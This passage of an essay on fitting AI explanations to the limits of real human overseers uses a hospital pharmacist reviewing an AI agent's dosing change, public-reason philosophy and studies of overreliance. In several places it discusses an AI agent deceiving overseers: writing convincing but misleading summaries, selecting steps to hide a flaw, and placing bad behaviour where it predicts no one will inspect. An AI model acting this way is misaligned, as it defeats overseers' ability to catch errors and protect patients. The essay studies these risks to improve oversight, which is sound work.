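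According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, Gaus thinks social rules must be justifiable to imaginary, partly idealised versions of real people. These imaginary people hold the beliefs that their real counterparts would be justified in holding after a respectable amount of good reasoning, starting from those counterparts' own values and level of moral reasoning. This standard is more demanding than taking people as they are, since people can withhold agreement out of laziness, obstinacy or confusion. But it is well short of perfect reasoning, and real people must be able to follow their idealised counterparts' thinking. Such a varied group may not agree on any rules.

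Gaus, like Paakkunainen, appeals to fair criticism. He argues that it makes no sense to resent someone for breaking a rule if she had no sufficient reason to accept it. Taylor objects that conscientious SS officers often deserved resentment, even if respectable reasoning from their own convictions would have left those convictions intact. Paakkunainen's constraint does not settle whether the officers had decisive reasons to act differently, but it allows that they may have had such reasons even if they could not have been moved by them at the time. Because Gaus limits a person's reasons to those within her reach, his view implies that some terrible people lack the reasons we most want them to have.

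*Having a Reason and Distributive Justice in the Order of Public Reason* (Baccarini, 2013) reports that Gaus defines a respectable amount of reasoning as the amount a normal conscientious person would do. Baccarini finds this unclear. A reason may have a defeater that is easy to discover, which may itself have a defeater that is only slightly harder to discover, and so on, with no obvious place to stop. Donald Moon adds that, given enough time and good arguments, a person might come to see her belief in God or the free market as a childish fantasy. If the reasons that count are the ones she would have at that point, the theory has lost its connection with actual people, and philosophers might as well argue directly about what everyone ought to believe. Steven Wall and Richard Arneson accept that outcome and defend full rationality as the standard.

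Gaus replies that full rationality would not produce agreement. People start from different beliefs, which affect what they are later justified in believing. Even the order in which someone revises her beliefs can change where she ends up. Baccarini points to more hopeful philosophers, such as Keith Lehrer, who showed that people can converge if they interact often enough and each treats the others as at least somewhat reliable. But the dispute about convergence does not settle the threshold for how much reasoning an ordinary person must do. Even if Gaus is right that perfect reasoners would disagree, he would still need to tell his critics where that threshold lies.

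As a safeguard, Gaus lets us override someone's view of her own reasons only if we can show beyond reasonable doubt that she is mistaken, which is rarely possible on complicated moral questions. Baccarini suspects that this brings Gaus close to requiring people's actual agreement, and would not mind if it did. Gaus (2013) replies to Baccarini and others in *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, though he declines to rebut them point by point. He emphasises that an autonomous person judges from her own perspective whether she can endorse her society's moral rules, and does not reject them merely because she can imagine better ones.

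The vagueness seems tolerable. Courts work with equally vague standards, such as reasonable care, and some cases are clear. A conscientious pharmacist would clearly compare a dose with a table, and clearly wouldn't learn to program in order to review one change. The 200 steps are harder to place, because a conscientious person with a free week might well work through them. Gaus's threshold limits the amount of reasoning but not the time it takes, so we can't use it to determine what is accessible to someone with ten minutes.

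Gaus makes his standard easier to meet by allowing people to rely on one another. As Baccarini explains, those who have reasoned more than the respectable amount can pass on their conclusions to others, who don't need to be able to repeat the steps but do need reasons to trust them. Without such reasons, they have no obligation to defer to experts. Paakkunainen's doubts about advisers don't contradict this, because she is asking which reasons apply to a person, while Gaus is asking which ones a person has. A pharmacist who knows that a programmer is careful can acquire a reason to reject the change just by hearing the programmer say that step 150 is dangerous. It is harder to say whether she can trust the AI agent's own account in the same way, since she is reviewing the agent's work.

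Eric Mack makes a different objection, that Gaus overlooks the possibility of *giving* people reasons. Deliberating includes deciding whether to take up a consideration one did not have before, so drawing someone's attention to it is already a way of reasoning with her. If Mack is right, the writer of an explanation partly determines which reasons are within the reader's reach.

### Accessible and intelligible public reasons

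Political philosophers ask a similar question about laws. Public reason liberals hold that the state may coerce people only on grounds it can justify to each of them, but they disagree about which reasons can contribute to such a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* sets out three requirements, which differ in whether people must share the reason itself and whether they must share the evaluative standards, such as moral principles and rules of evidence, by which they judge it.

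Suppose a town is considering whether to cancel the old debts of its poorest households. One resident is in favour because her scripture commands people to forgive debts. Her reason is *intelligible* if the other residents regard it as justified for her by her own standards, even if they reject those standards. A second resident relies on an economic forecast. His reason is *accessible* if everyone regards it as justified for him by standards they all hold, such as the ordinary rules of statistics, though some may prefer a different forecast. A reason is *shareable* if everyone regards it as justified for each of them by common standards. One such reason might be that poor families would keep their homes.

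Vallier (2011), in *Against Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, describes accessible reasons as open to criticism and possible for reasonable people to evaluate. He prefers the weaker demand for intelligibility. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberal Politics and Public Faith Beyond Separation* summarises his complaint that accessibility excludes too many of the reasons citizens have, and so fails to respect their integrity and takes too narrow a view of reasonable disagreement.

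Badano and Bonotti (2019), in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, argue that intelligibility admits too many reasons and shareability too few. Vallier counts a person's reason as accessible if she makes no "gross epistemic error" by the common standards. Badano and Bonotti suggest that such errors include ignoring a counterexample to a generalisation and mistaking a sufficient condition for a necessary one. They also argue that the common standards must be fairly abstract. If the standards specified exactly how to weigh every piece of evidence, people with the same information would always reach the same conclusion, and accessibility would turn into shareability. Arguments from climate science therefore count as accessible because citizens agree on the scientific method, even though scientists dispute particular models.

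The climate example uses "accessible" in a sense far from the one an overseer needs, since hardly any citizen could check a climate model. By the same standard, all 200 steps might be accessible to the pharmacist, because she accepts logic and pharmacology, even if she could never work through the argument. Intelligibility would help her even less, because she could agree that the change is justified by the agent's own standards without knowing whether those standards are any good.

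Besch (2017), in *On justification, idealization, and discursive purchase*, offers a test closer to her situation. "Discursive purchase" is his term for how much say a person has in a justification, given the beliefs and abilities she actually has. The more a standard idealises people, the less say actual people have. Besch argues that a standard idealises too much if actual people have no real option of rejecting a proposal in a way that counts. A hospital would fail this test if it accepted the pharmacist's refusal only when she identified the faulty line of code, because she could not do that.

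Besch writes about moral and political principles, whose validity may partly depend on whether people can accept them. The safety of a dose, by contrast, does not depend on the pharmacist's agreement. But she can prevent harm only if the hospital acts on objections she is able to make, such as "this dose looks too high".

### Four degrees of access

An "accessible" reason can mean several things, and the differences are large for someone with ten minutes. Suppose step 12 of the justification assumes the software will use each patient's latest kidney test, but at step 150 the software reuses the result from the patient's last admission. A patient whose kidneys have failed since then would receive a dangerous dose.

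At a minimum, the agent can *disclose* the fault by including it somewhere in what it gives the pharmacist. The full text does this, but a half-page summary that omits step 150 does not. Even an undisclosed fault would satisfy Paakkunainen's constraint, because the pharmacist could in principle investigate the code herself. Disclosure helps an auditor who searches the text later, but it does little for a reader who has three seconds for each step and must connect two steps that are 138 apart.

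She may also read step 150 and fail to *understand* it. If it reads "renal clearance is cached at session initialisation", she will recognise the kidney measurement and not much else. If it instead reads "The software will use the kidney result from the patient's last admission", she would probably see the danger at once. If the agent doesn't put it that way, a programmer she trusts could tell her that the step is dangerous, which on Gaus's account may be reason enough. But she can understand a claim without knowing whether it's true. She would find it just as easy to follow a false statement that the software always uses the latest result.

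The pharmacist can't confirm from the code which result the software uses, but she can *check* the change by comparing the new doses for twenty past patients with the hospital's dosing table. The table is a common standard of the kind Badano and Bonotti have in mind, and it is much easier to apply than the scientific method. If one of the twenty had kidneys that failed between admissions, that patient's new dose will be visibly too high. She could notice this without understanding step 150, so a reader can sometimes check a change without following how it works. But if none of the twenty had that problem, every case will look fine and she may approve a dangerous change.

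Finally, the pharmacist has to be able to *act on the reason in time*. At thirty seconds per case, twenty cases take the whole ten minutes. She can reject the change early if the patient whose case reveals the bad dose is third on the list, but if he is last, she reaches him as her time runs out. If the hospital's system installs the change automatically after ten minutes and she spots the bad dose in the eleventh, she understands the reason and has checked it, but can no longer use it to stop the change.

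## The argument for fitting explanations to actual overseers

A pharmacist who learns of a bad dose one minute too late has received a reason she can't use. Cases like hers suggest a general argument for writing explanations to suit the people who actually read them. It has four premises:

1. In oversight, an explanation is there to make the overseer's verdict track whether the output is good.
2. It can do this only through reasoning that the overseer carries out.
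3. That reasoning has known limits.
4. The explanation that would be best for an ideal reader can be worse for a limited one.

Designers should therefore choose explanations by how well actual overseers judge when using them, not by how well an ideal reader would. This argument is a reconstruction. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have each defended parts of it, usually for other purposes. It seems valid, so the interesting objections are to its premises.

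### Good verdicts and full records

An overseer's verdict tracks whether an output is good if the overseer approves the output when it is good and would have rejected it if it had been bad. The term comes from philosophical work on machines. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. A pharmacist who approves every change will usually be right if most changes are safe, but her verdicts don't track safety because she would approve an unsafe change too.

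Critch and Krueger come close to the first premise when they write that explanations should inform people, "never to appease or convince them". They argue that a system trained to produce convincing explanations is in effect trained to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this could happen without anyone intending it. Tired overseers approve fluent rationales quickly, developers count the approvals as successes and train on them, and the system learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose this feedback loop as a risk and have not measured it.

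One objection is that explanations have uses besides oversight. The family, a court or the hospital's auditors may want all 200 steps if the new software injures a patient. Anyone who appeals against a decision needs to know its grounds, and a summary may omit them.

Baum and colleagues treat later inspection as central to oversight. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing only its overall pattern of behaviour would miss too much. They suggest that she set rules beforehand, including conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her, then read its logs and justifications afterwards and revise the rules. Because she had the chance to take precautions, she has to answer for what the agent does even when she is not at fault, and half a page of explanation would be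 a poor basis for doing so.

Layered explanations meet most of this objection because no single text has to serve everybody. The pharmacist gets half a page, with each line linked to the steps behind it, and the hospital stores the whole justification with the agent's log. The layers must agree, or the half page might reassure the pharmacist while the stored record contains the fault. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summaries with its raw logs to find where the summaries differ from what the agent did.

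Layering doesn't settle what goes on the front page, which is still meant to help the pharmacist reach the right verdict. The auditor isn't an ideal reader either and would benefit from an index.

### Proof without understanding

The premise that explanations work only through the overseer's own reasoning also resembles a published claim. Mitchell and colleagues write that explanations operate on people's cognitive capacities, and that using AI agents can wear those capacities down. But an overseer might not need an explanation if she had a certificate, evidence that a machine can check from beginning to end.

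In a recent example from mathematics, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026, using a research system that ran an unreleased model from the AI developer Anthropic. The conjecture is about polynomials of degree d that take a string of bits as input and give a value between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is, roughly, how much flipping it tends to change the value. If the value varies appreciably, at least one bit must have an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d, however long the string is. The new proof gives a lower bound of about 1/d⁶.

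As PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains, most of the dramatic speed-ups known for quantum computers depend on a rare pattern hidden in the input. Nobody knew whether such speed-ups were also possible on random inputs, which almost never contain such a pattern. The theorem shows that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer look-ups than an ordinary computer needs.

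PSI published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. In 2019 he had blogged about an earlier attempt to prove the same conjecture, which turned out to be wrong.

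If Aaronson can reasonably believe a proof he has not followed, a pharmacist could reasonably approve a change without following the reasoning behind it, as long as it came with an equally good certificate. She would not need to read the 200 steps or the half page.

She would still have some reasoning to do. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), PSI's documentation reports that the final theorems passed the check without gaps or added assumptions, and that two independent implementations of Lean repeated it. The documentation also leaves a human reader to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture that Aaronson and Ambainis published. Lean can't do this for her, but for an expert it is far less work than following the proof.

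People also have to work out what a certified statement implies, and a certificate that the proof is correct does not prevent mistakes about this. The theorem rules out one kind of quantum speed-up, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and does not affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers. Aaronson complains that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos nevertheless told 137,000 followers that the proof had ended the dream of quantum supremacy, the hope that quantum computers will far outperform ordinary ones on some tasks.

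The premise therefore needs a more modest reading. An overseer has to reason about what the machine checked and whether that is what she needed to know, but she may not have to follow the reasoning behind an output.

A more important reply is that most oversight questions have no formal specification. Aaronson and Ambainis stated their conjecture exactly years before anyone proved it, but nobody has stated exactly what makes a dosing policy good for patients. Some parts can be made exact, such as a rule that no dose may exceed the hospital's maximum for a patient's kidney function. A machine could check that rule and save the pharmacist some work, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for properties that require no judgement.

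But a specification can contain the same mistake as the software. If the specification refers to "the kidney result on file" rather than the latest one, the software can use an old result and still meet the specification. Someone who knows how fast kidneys can fail has to read the specification and point out the mistake.

Critch and Krueger are more hopeful about formal methods, especially for questions that can't safely be tested, such as whether a powerful system will overthrow human society. Engineers likewise use physics as well as tests to argue that bridges and rockets will hold. Critch and Krueger accept, though, that stating safety criteria on the scale of a society may first require progress in other fields, such as the modeling of human thinking. They would also keep some specifications secret from developers, who might otherwise fix only the problems that the published checks detect.

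The conjecture's certificate did not meet every reader's needs. The day after PSI's announcement, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explained the argument to other mathematicians in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. They organised it around four main steps and accepted a weaker bound than the original to bring out the key ideas. A reader without cognitive limits would gain more from the stronger theorem, but this version is probably the better place to start for a mathematician who wants to understand why the conjecture is true.

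### Training, tools and teams

The limits on overseers' reasoning affect specialists too. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 people with experience in machine learning to answer questions about a dataset and a model trained on it. Those given tools that explain a model's predictions with charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without the tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder, but people using them also settled for inaccurate answers and found that the work took more effort. Prior experience with machine learning did not seem to help. Kaur and colleagues attribute the results to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. This explanation fits the results well, although time and accuracy alone can't show why people stopped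 looking.

One objection is that hospitals don't have to accept their overseers' limits. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are typically experts in the relevant field or people trained to detect AI failures. Mitchell and colleagues list many further measures. Overseers can learn which errors to expect, regularly do the underlying work without AI, and share long tasks in shifts. Managers can also plant known errors in an agent's output and give a break or more training to anyone who misses them.

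AI systems can also help people think. Critch and Krueger call this AI-assisted deliberation and hope it will let people weigh arguments too complex for them to discover or fully reason about alone. They compare it to the help a busy executive gets from expert advisers, who make difficult choices easier to evaluate but are also well placed to manipulate the executive.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that the work itself erodes the skills that training builds. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a system does on its own, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues think this irony of automation now applies to AI agents. They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action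 in the middle of a long plan. This difference is real, but much of their evidence comes from users' own reports and from studies of other kinds of automation, so it is unclear how quickly the skills of people who oversee agents decline.

Effective oversight also becomes difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with other agents and subagents, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. A hospital can hire more pharmacists to check an agent's work, but the agent can increase its output much faster than the hospital can recruit.

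Teams can also miss conflicts between steps assigned to different reviewers. Ten reviewers who each took 20 steps could read the whole justification in ten minutes, but each could compare only the 190 pairs of steps within their own share. Together they would cover 1,900 of the 19,900 pairs, or less than a tenth. The first reviewer would read step 12 and the eighth would read step 150, which conflicts with it, so each might find nothing wrong. To catch the fault, each reviewer would need to know what the others' steps assume, so the team would still need an explanation fitted to its readers.

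The objection is right that overseers' limits can change, and designers should not treat one tired person at a screen as the only possible overseer. Training, tools and teams change which overseer an explanation should fit, but every overseer still needs explanations fitted to their limits.

### How more information can make a reader worse off

The best explanation for an ideal reader could be worse for someone else. Additional accurate information never harms an ideal reader, because she can effortlessly ignore whatever is useless. It can harm people who need time or effort to process it.

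*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) proves this in a model where the reader is perfectly rational except that paying attention takes effort. A teacher wants a student to do well in an exam where the right answer θ to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can answer with any number a between −1 and 1, and loses (a − θ)² points. Learning takes effort equal to κ‖ν − μ‖², where μ is his beliefs before studying, ν is his beliefs afterwards, and κ is how hard he finds it to pay attention. The teacher cares about the points but not the effort. She decides what information to make available, and he decides how much of it to take in.

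When κ is neither very low nor very high, the teacher does best to withhold some information. If she discloses everything, the student saves effort in ways that suit him but lower his score. By limiting the information, she can get him to focus more on the most relevant distinctions. If attention takes fairly little effort, she should present some of the true or false answers as uncertain. If it takes more effort, she should exaggerate some of the uncertain ones.

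Lipnowski and colleagues also mention work on juries by Lester, Persico and Visschers, who give examples in which a judge reduces sentencing errors by excluding evidence. Examining evidence takes effort, so jurors look at only some of what the judge admits, and they may not choose the most important evidence.

However, full disclosure is always best in the model if the world can be in only two states, because there is only one distinction to learn. This exception doesn't justify giving the pharmacist all 200 steps, even though she only wants to know whether a change is safe or unsafe. The student's effort in the model depends on how far his beliefs move, not on the length of the text, so extracting "unsafe" from 200 steps takes him no more effort than reading it in one sentence. The pharmacist has to spend effort on every step she reads. Because of this difference, the model is not direct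 evidence about her, but it shows that withholding information can help even a rational reader with a well-meaning adviser. The model also makes some distortion part of the best policy, which might be acceptable in exam coaching but would be alarming in a hospital.

### The pharmacist's chances

The most serious worry about shortening an explanation is that the omitted part may contain the evidence against the output. Invented numbers help show when this worry is decisive.

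Suppose exactly one of the 200 steps contains a flaw. The pharmacist takes 30 seconds to read a step properly, so she can read 20 steps in ten minutes. If she reads the flawed step, she notices the flaw with probability 0.8. With the full account and no idea where to look, she reads 20 steps at random, so her chance of catching the flaw is 20/200 × 0.8 = 0.08.

Suppose she instead gets a 20-step account and reads all of it. If q is the chance that those 20 steps include the flawed one, she catches the flaw with probability 0.8q. q depends on who chooses the steps. It is 0 if the author chooses them to hide the flaw and 0.1 if they are chosen at random. It might be 0.7 if a rival critic chooses them, such as a second AI system that gains by finding faults in the first one's work. The table compares the pharmacist with an ideal reader.

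| What the reader receives | Chance the pharmacist catches the flaw | Chance an ideal reader catches it |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 steps | 0.08 | 1 |
| 20 steps, author hides the flaw (q = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 20 steps chosen at random (q = 0.1) | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 20 steps chosen by a rival critic (q = 0.7) | 0.56 | 0.7 |

The critic's selection lowers the ideal reader's chance of catching the flaw from 1 to 0.7, but it makes the pharmacist seven times as likely to catch it. This is the reversal that the fourth premise describes, and it requires only that the pharmacist be short of time, not that she be biased or careless.

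Shortening the account does not by itself improve her chance of catching the flaw. A random 20 steps leave that chance unchanged, and 20 steps chosen by a dishonest author reduce it to zero. She gains only if the selector is better than she is at finding the flaw. If experience lets her choose well from the full text, so that the steps she reads include the flaw 30% of the time, her chance of catching it with the full account is 0.24. The critic still helps her, but a random selection would now make her much worse off. An expert may therefore have good reason to resent a summary that a beginner needs.

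The full account protects less against a dishonest author than the figure of 0.08 suggests, because that figure assumes the pharmacist reads steps at random. Many people start at the top. If she does, she stops at step 20 and has no chance of finding a fault at step 150, so a dishonest author can disclose every step and still hide the flaw. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could keep its bad behaviour there.

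Some flaws show only when the reader sees two steps together. The chance that 20 random steps include both of them is 20/200 × 19/199, or slightly under 1%, so the pharmacist's chance of catching such a flaw with the full account falls to about 0.008. A critic that finds the conflict can show the two steps side by side. Reading steps at random becomes less useful the more they depend on one another, and the steps in long pieces of software depend heavily on one another.

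With a layered explanation, the pharmacist can hedge by reading 16 of the critic's 20 steps and spending the remaining two minutes on four random steps from the other 180. If the critic's choice includes the flaw 70% of the time, this lowers her chance of catching it from 56% to about 45%. If the selector hides flaws, the random steps give her only a 1.8% chance of catching each one, but about a 59% chance of catching at least one in fifty. Spot checks of this size therefore work reasonably well for detecting a dishonest selector over many cases, but they do very little to protect the next patient.

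This all depends on q, and the 0.7 is a guess. Debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, relies on the rival system being able and willing to find the flaw. A rival that shares the first system's blind spots could be worse at finding it than an experienced pharmacist.

The table also leaves out false alarms. An explanation that frightened the pharmacist into rejecting every change would catch every flaw, but her verdicts would no longer depend on whether a change was flawed. Suppose that 5 of every 100 changes are flawed. With the critic's selection she catches 2.8 of them on average, compared with 0.4 when she reads the full text at random. If the critic's accusations also lead her to reject a tenth of the 95 sound changes, she blocks nine or ten good changes to stop two or three more bad ones. That tradeoff could be reasonable for software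 that sets drug doses, but hardly for an agent renaming some files.

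## Whether explanations help people catch AI errors

The pharmacist example used invented chances of catching a flaw. Researchers have measured real ones, usually by giving people a series of problems with an AI system's answer to each. They choose the problems so that the system gets a known share of them wrong. Some people see only the answers, while others also see explanations. Overreliance is the share of the system's wrong answers that people accept. Some researchers instead report error recovery, the share that people replace with the right answer.

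Most of these researchers use "explanation" only for a justification in words or for highlights on a text or picture. But a probability or a list of sources can also help an overseer judge an answer, and some of the most informative experiments compare these kinds of help.

### Early results

The original hope was that a wrong answer would come with a visibly bad explanation, prompting the reader to look more closely. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), found little sign of this. In one of their tasks, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation left accuracy at about 89%.

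When the system was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate, both on the beer reviews and on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the system's two most likely answers, and an adaptive version that explained the second answer only when the system was unsure. The adaptive version seemed to keep some of the advantages of both approaches, but its effect was smaller outside the beer reviews.

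It matters that this system was only about as accurate as the people. If people are right 70% of the time and a system is right 95% of the time, an explanation that only made everyone trust the system would raise accuracy by 25 points and look like a success. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many of the reported benefits of explanations come from studies where the system was more accurate than the people. When the two are about equally accurate, they write, explanations seem to make people more likely to accept the system's answers, whether right or wrong.

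One remedy was to make people think before they could rely on the system, for example by making them wait for its explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, this reduced overreliance but also led people to reject correct answers more often. People also did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so overseers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing explanations.

### When checking is easier than doing

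Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people in the earlier experiments were making a fairly sensible choice when they accepted the AI's answers without checking them. Checking a written explanation of the answer to a reading comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question oneself. If checking is as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the answer.

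On this account, people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them. In a simple version, checking is worthwhile when p × b > c, where p is the chance that checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, b is the value of a right answer, and c is the effort of checking. An explanation reduces overreliance if it lowers c enough, but not if reading it is as hard as solving the original problem.

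Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested one. The system was right on 80% of the mazes, close to what people managed alone in pilot tests. Some people also saw a line tracing the system's route, which went through a wall when the suggested exit was wrong.

In the first study, half of 340 people saw the line and half saw only the suggestion. The line made no difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 squares. It also made no clear difference on 25 by 25 mazes, though Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help there. On 50 by 50 mazes, which are hard to solve unaided, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall.

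The second study replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right, up". An ideal reader could catch the same errors with either, but actual readers accepted more wrong exits with the directions than with the line. With the directions, they did no better than people who had no explanation. This is good evidence that explanations with nearly the same content can differ greatly in how much they help a reader with limited cognitive capacity.

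In a smaller exploratory study, the line turned blue once it had crossed a wall, which made the errors harder to miss. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. They faced only about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true acceptance rate could be a few per cent, but it is clearly low.

In one of the other two studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and people overrelied on the system less at the higher rate. The system was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, so perfect checking could have earned people roughly 12 cents more per maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent more at the lower one. In the last study, they measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation, adapting the method Westbrook and colleagues used to put a monetary value on mental effort. Out of a possible 100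 credits, people gave up about 19 more for the line than for the written directions.

The main reason for caution is that a line through a maze is close to a proof. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, and if it crosses a wall, the system has made a mistake. Few explanations of AI outputs can be checked this way. A paragraph arguing that a dose is safe can read just as well when the dose is dangerous. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used ideal explanations and that little was at stake. Their result is that people will use an easy check if they have one, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title. The pharmacist has an easy check in the hospital's dosing table, but the agent's 200 steps are more like the written directions.

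### Puzzles in pictures and puzzles in words

The same kind of explanation may be easy to check in one task but take a lot of work to check in another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used logic problems from the LSAT and RAVEN puzzles, in which people choose the missing picture that completes the pattern in a grid of shapes.

In a first study of RAVEN puzzles, 27 people answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the picture that most affected a different model's answer. The explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. The analysis covered 206 cases in which a person had initially disagreed with the system. When the system was wrong, people were right about 34%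 of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

In a second study of 100 people, those who read fluent written explanations corrected 16.2% of the system's wrong answers, while those who saw only its estimated probability of being right corrected 37.5%. These figures would fit groups of 20 people who each saw four wrong answers, with 13 of 80 corrected in the first group and 30 of 80 in the second. But a test across all four kinds of help gave p = .055, which is not significant at the usual threshold of .05. If the kind of help made no difference, results would still vary at least this much in about one in 18 experiments.

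The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the two groups differed in more than the form of help they received. A larger sample would not fix this. The result is a weak basis for replacing explanations with probabilities, but it is a reason to run a better experiment.

On the LSAT problems, written explanations did best. Eighty people each answered ten problems, of which the system had answered six correctly.

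| Help given with the system's answer | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Estimated probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who saw the language model's explanations scored above 60%, the score someone would have got by accepting every answer. They scored 24 points higher than people who saw the answer without an explanation. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Even this group left more than half of the system's errors uncorrected.

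The gain in overall accuracy is statistically solid, but the gain in error recovery is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report identical test results for both, which looks like a copying mistake.

Cohen and colleagues originally called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and wrote in the abstract that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they posted a revision on 18 August 2026 with a new title and concluded in its abstract that "no single support strategy is universally effective". The blogger thinks they noticed that they had overstated their case in the first draft, and the results support this interpretation. In the old subtitle, they said that explanations by language models fail to improve the performance of human-AI teams, but the explanations improved it considerably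 on the LSAT problems. However, they still discuss a "persuasion paradox" in the November version.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the two tasks came out so differently because someone who reads about a picture has to turn the words back into shapes and hold them in mind while looking at the puzzle. An LSAT problem is already in words, so an explanation can divide it into steps that the reader checks one at a time. The researchers did not test this directly, but it fits what happened when people had to follow written directions through a maze.

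The system's probabilities tended to be higher for correct answers on the RAVEN puzzles, but on the LSAT problems they were usually very high whether or not the answer was correct, so people could learn almost nothing from them. A probability is about the shortest explanation there is, but a reader can use it to spot errors only if it is lower when the system is wrong.

### Which kinds of help cause overreliance

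The best evidence on how much of an explanation to show comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. Participants judged whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's language model, was factually accurate, which is a task that raters of language models do in practice. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

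Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the fact-checker's verdicts on the sentences where it was confident and left the rest to people. They then asked what help people should get with those remaining sentences, since the fact-checker was less accurate on them than people were.

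Separate groups of about 72 raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output and were compared with raters who had no help. Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters working alone, so on average they gained little or nothing. A verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance, even though the fact-checker was right roughly as often as its scores implied. A verdict alone did not cause a statistically significant drop in accuracy, though the result was close.

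Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that raised accuracy overall. Raters given this help were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the fact-checker was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Jain and colleagues report overall accuracy of 73.3% with this help and 69.3% without it, but their separate figures for right and wrong verdicts imply an unaided average nearer 67%, so the size of the overall gain is slightly unclear.

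Giving raters search results without the selected quotations made no difference, so showing the least information was not best either. The fact-checker was good at finding the relevant sentence on a web page, which raters otherwise had to do themselves. Jain and colleagues note that its quotations may often have been sound even when its verdict was wrong. Raters who had to reach their own conclusions could use the quotations without adopting its wrong verdict.

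When raters saw evidence and decided by majority vote, the combined system was right on 91.3% of all sentences. It made about 167 errors, while the fact-checker alone would have made about 236. This improvement is unusual, since a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Jain and colleagues, statistically summarized 106 experiments and found that people and AI systems working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them is more likely to help when the people are better than the system at the task, or when the system does only part of it. The DeepMind design met both conditions because it sent people the cases they were better at and provided a helper that did not give a verdict.

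The meta-analysis compares the human-AI team with its best member, which doesn't test whether explanations help, although it is sometimes taken as evidence against them. A hospital might need its pharmacist to review an agent's changes even if the agent is usually right, because somebody must be able to stop a dangerous change. That hospital needs to know how the same pharmacist performs with different kinds of explanation.

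When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, the raters had had more practice, and their unaided accuracy over the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, showing evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores now significantly reduced it. An explanation that suits beginners can therefore hurt their performance once they have more practice.

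### Good ideas rejected

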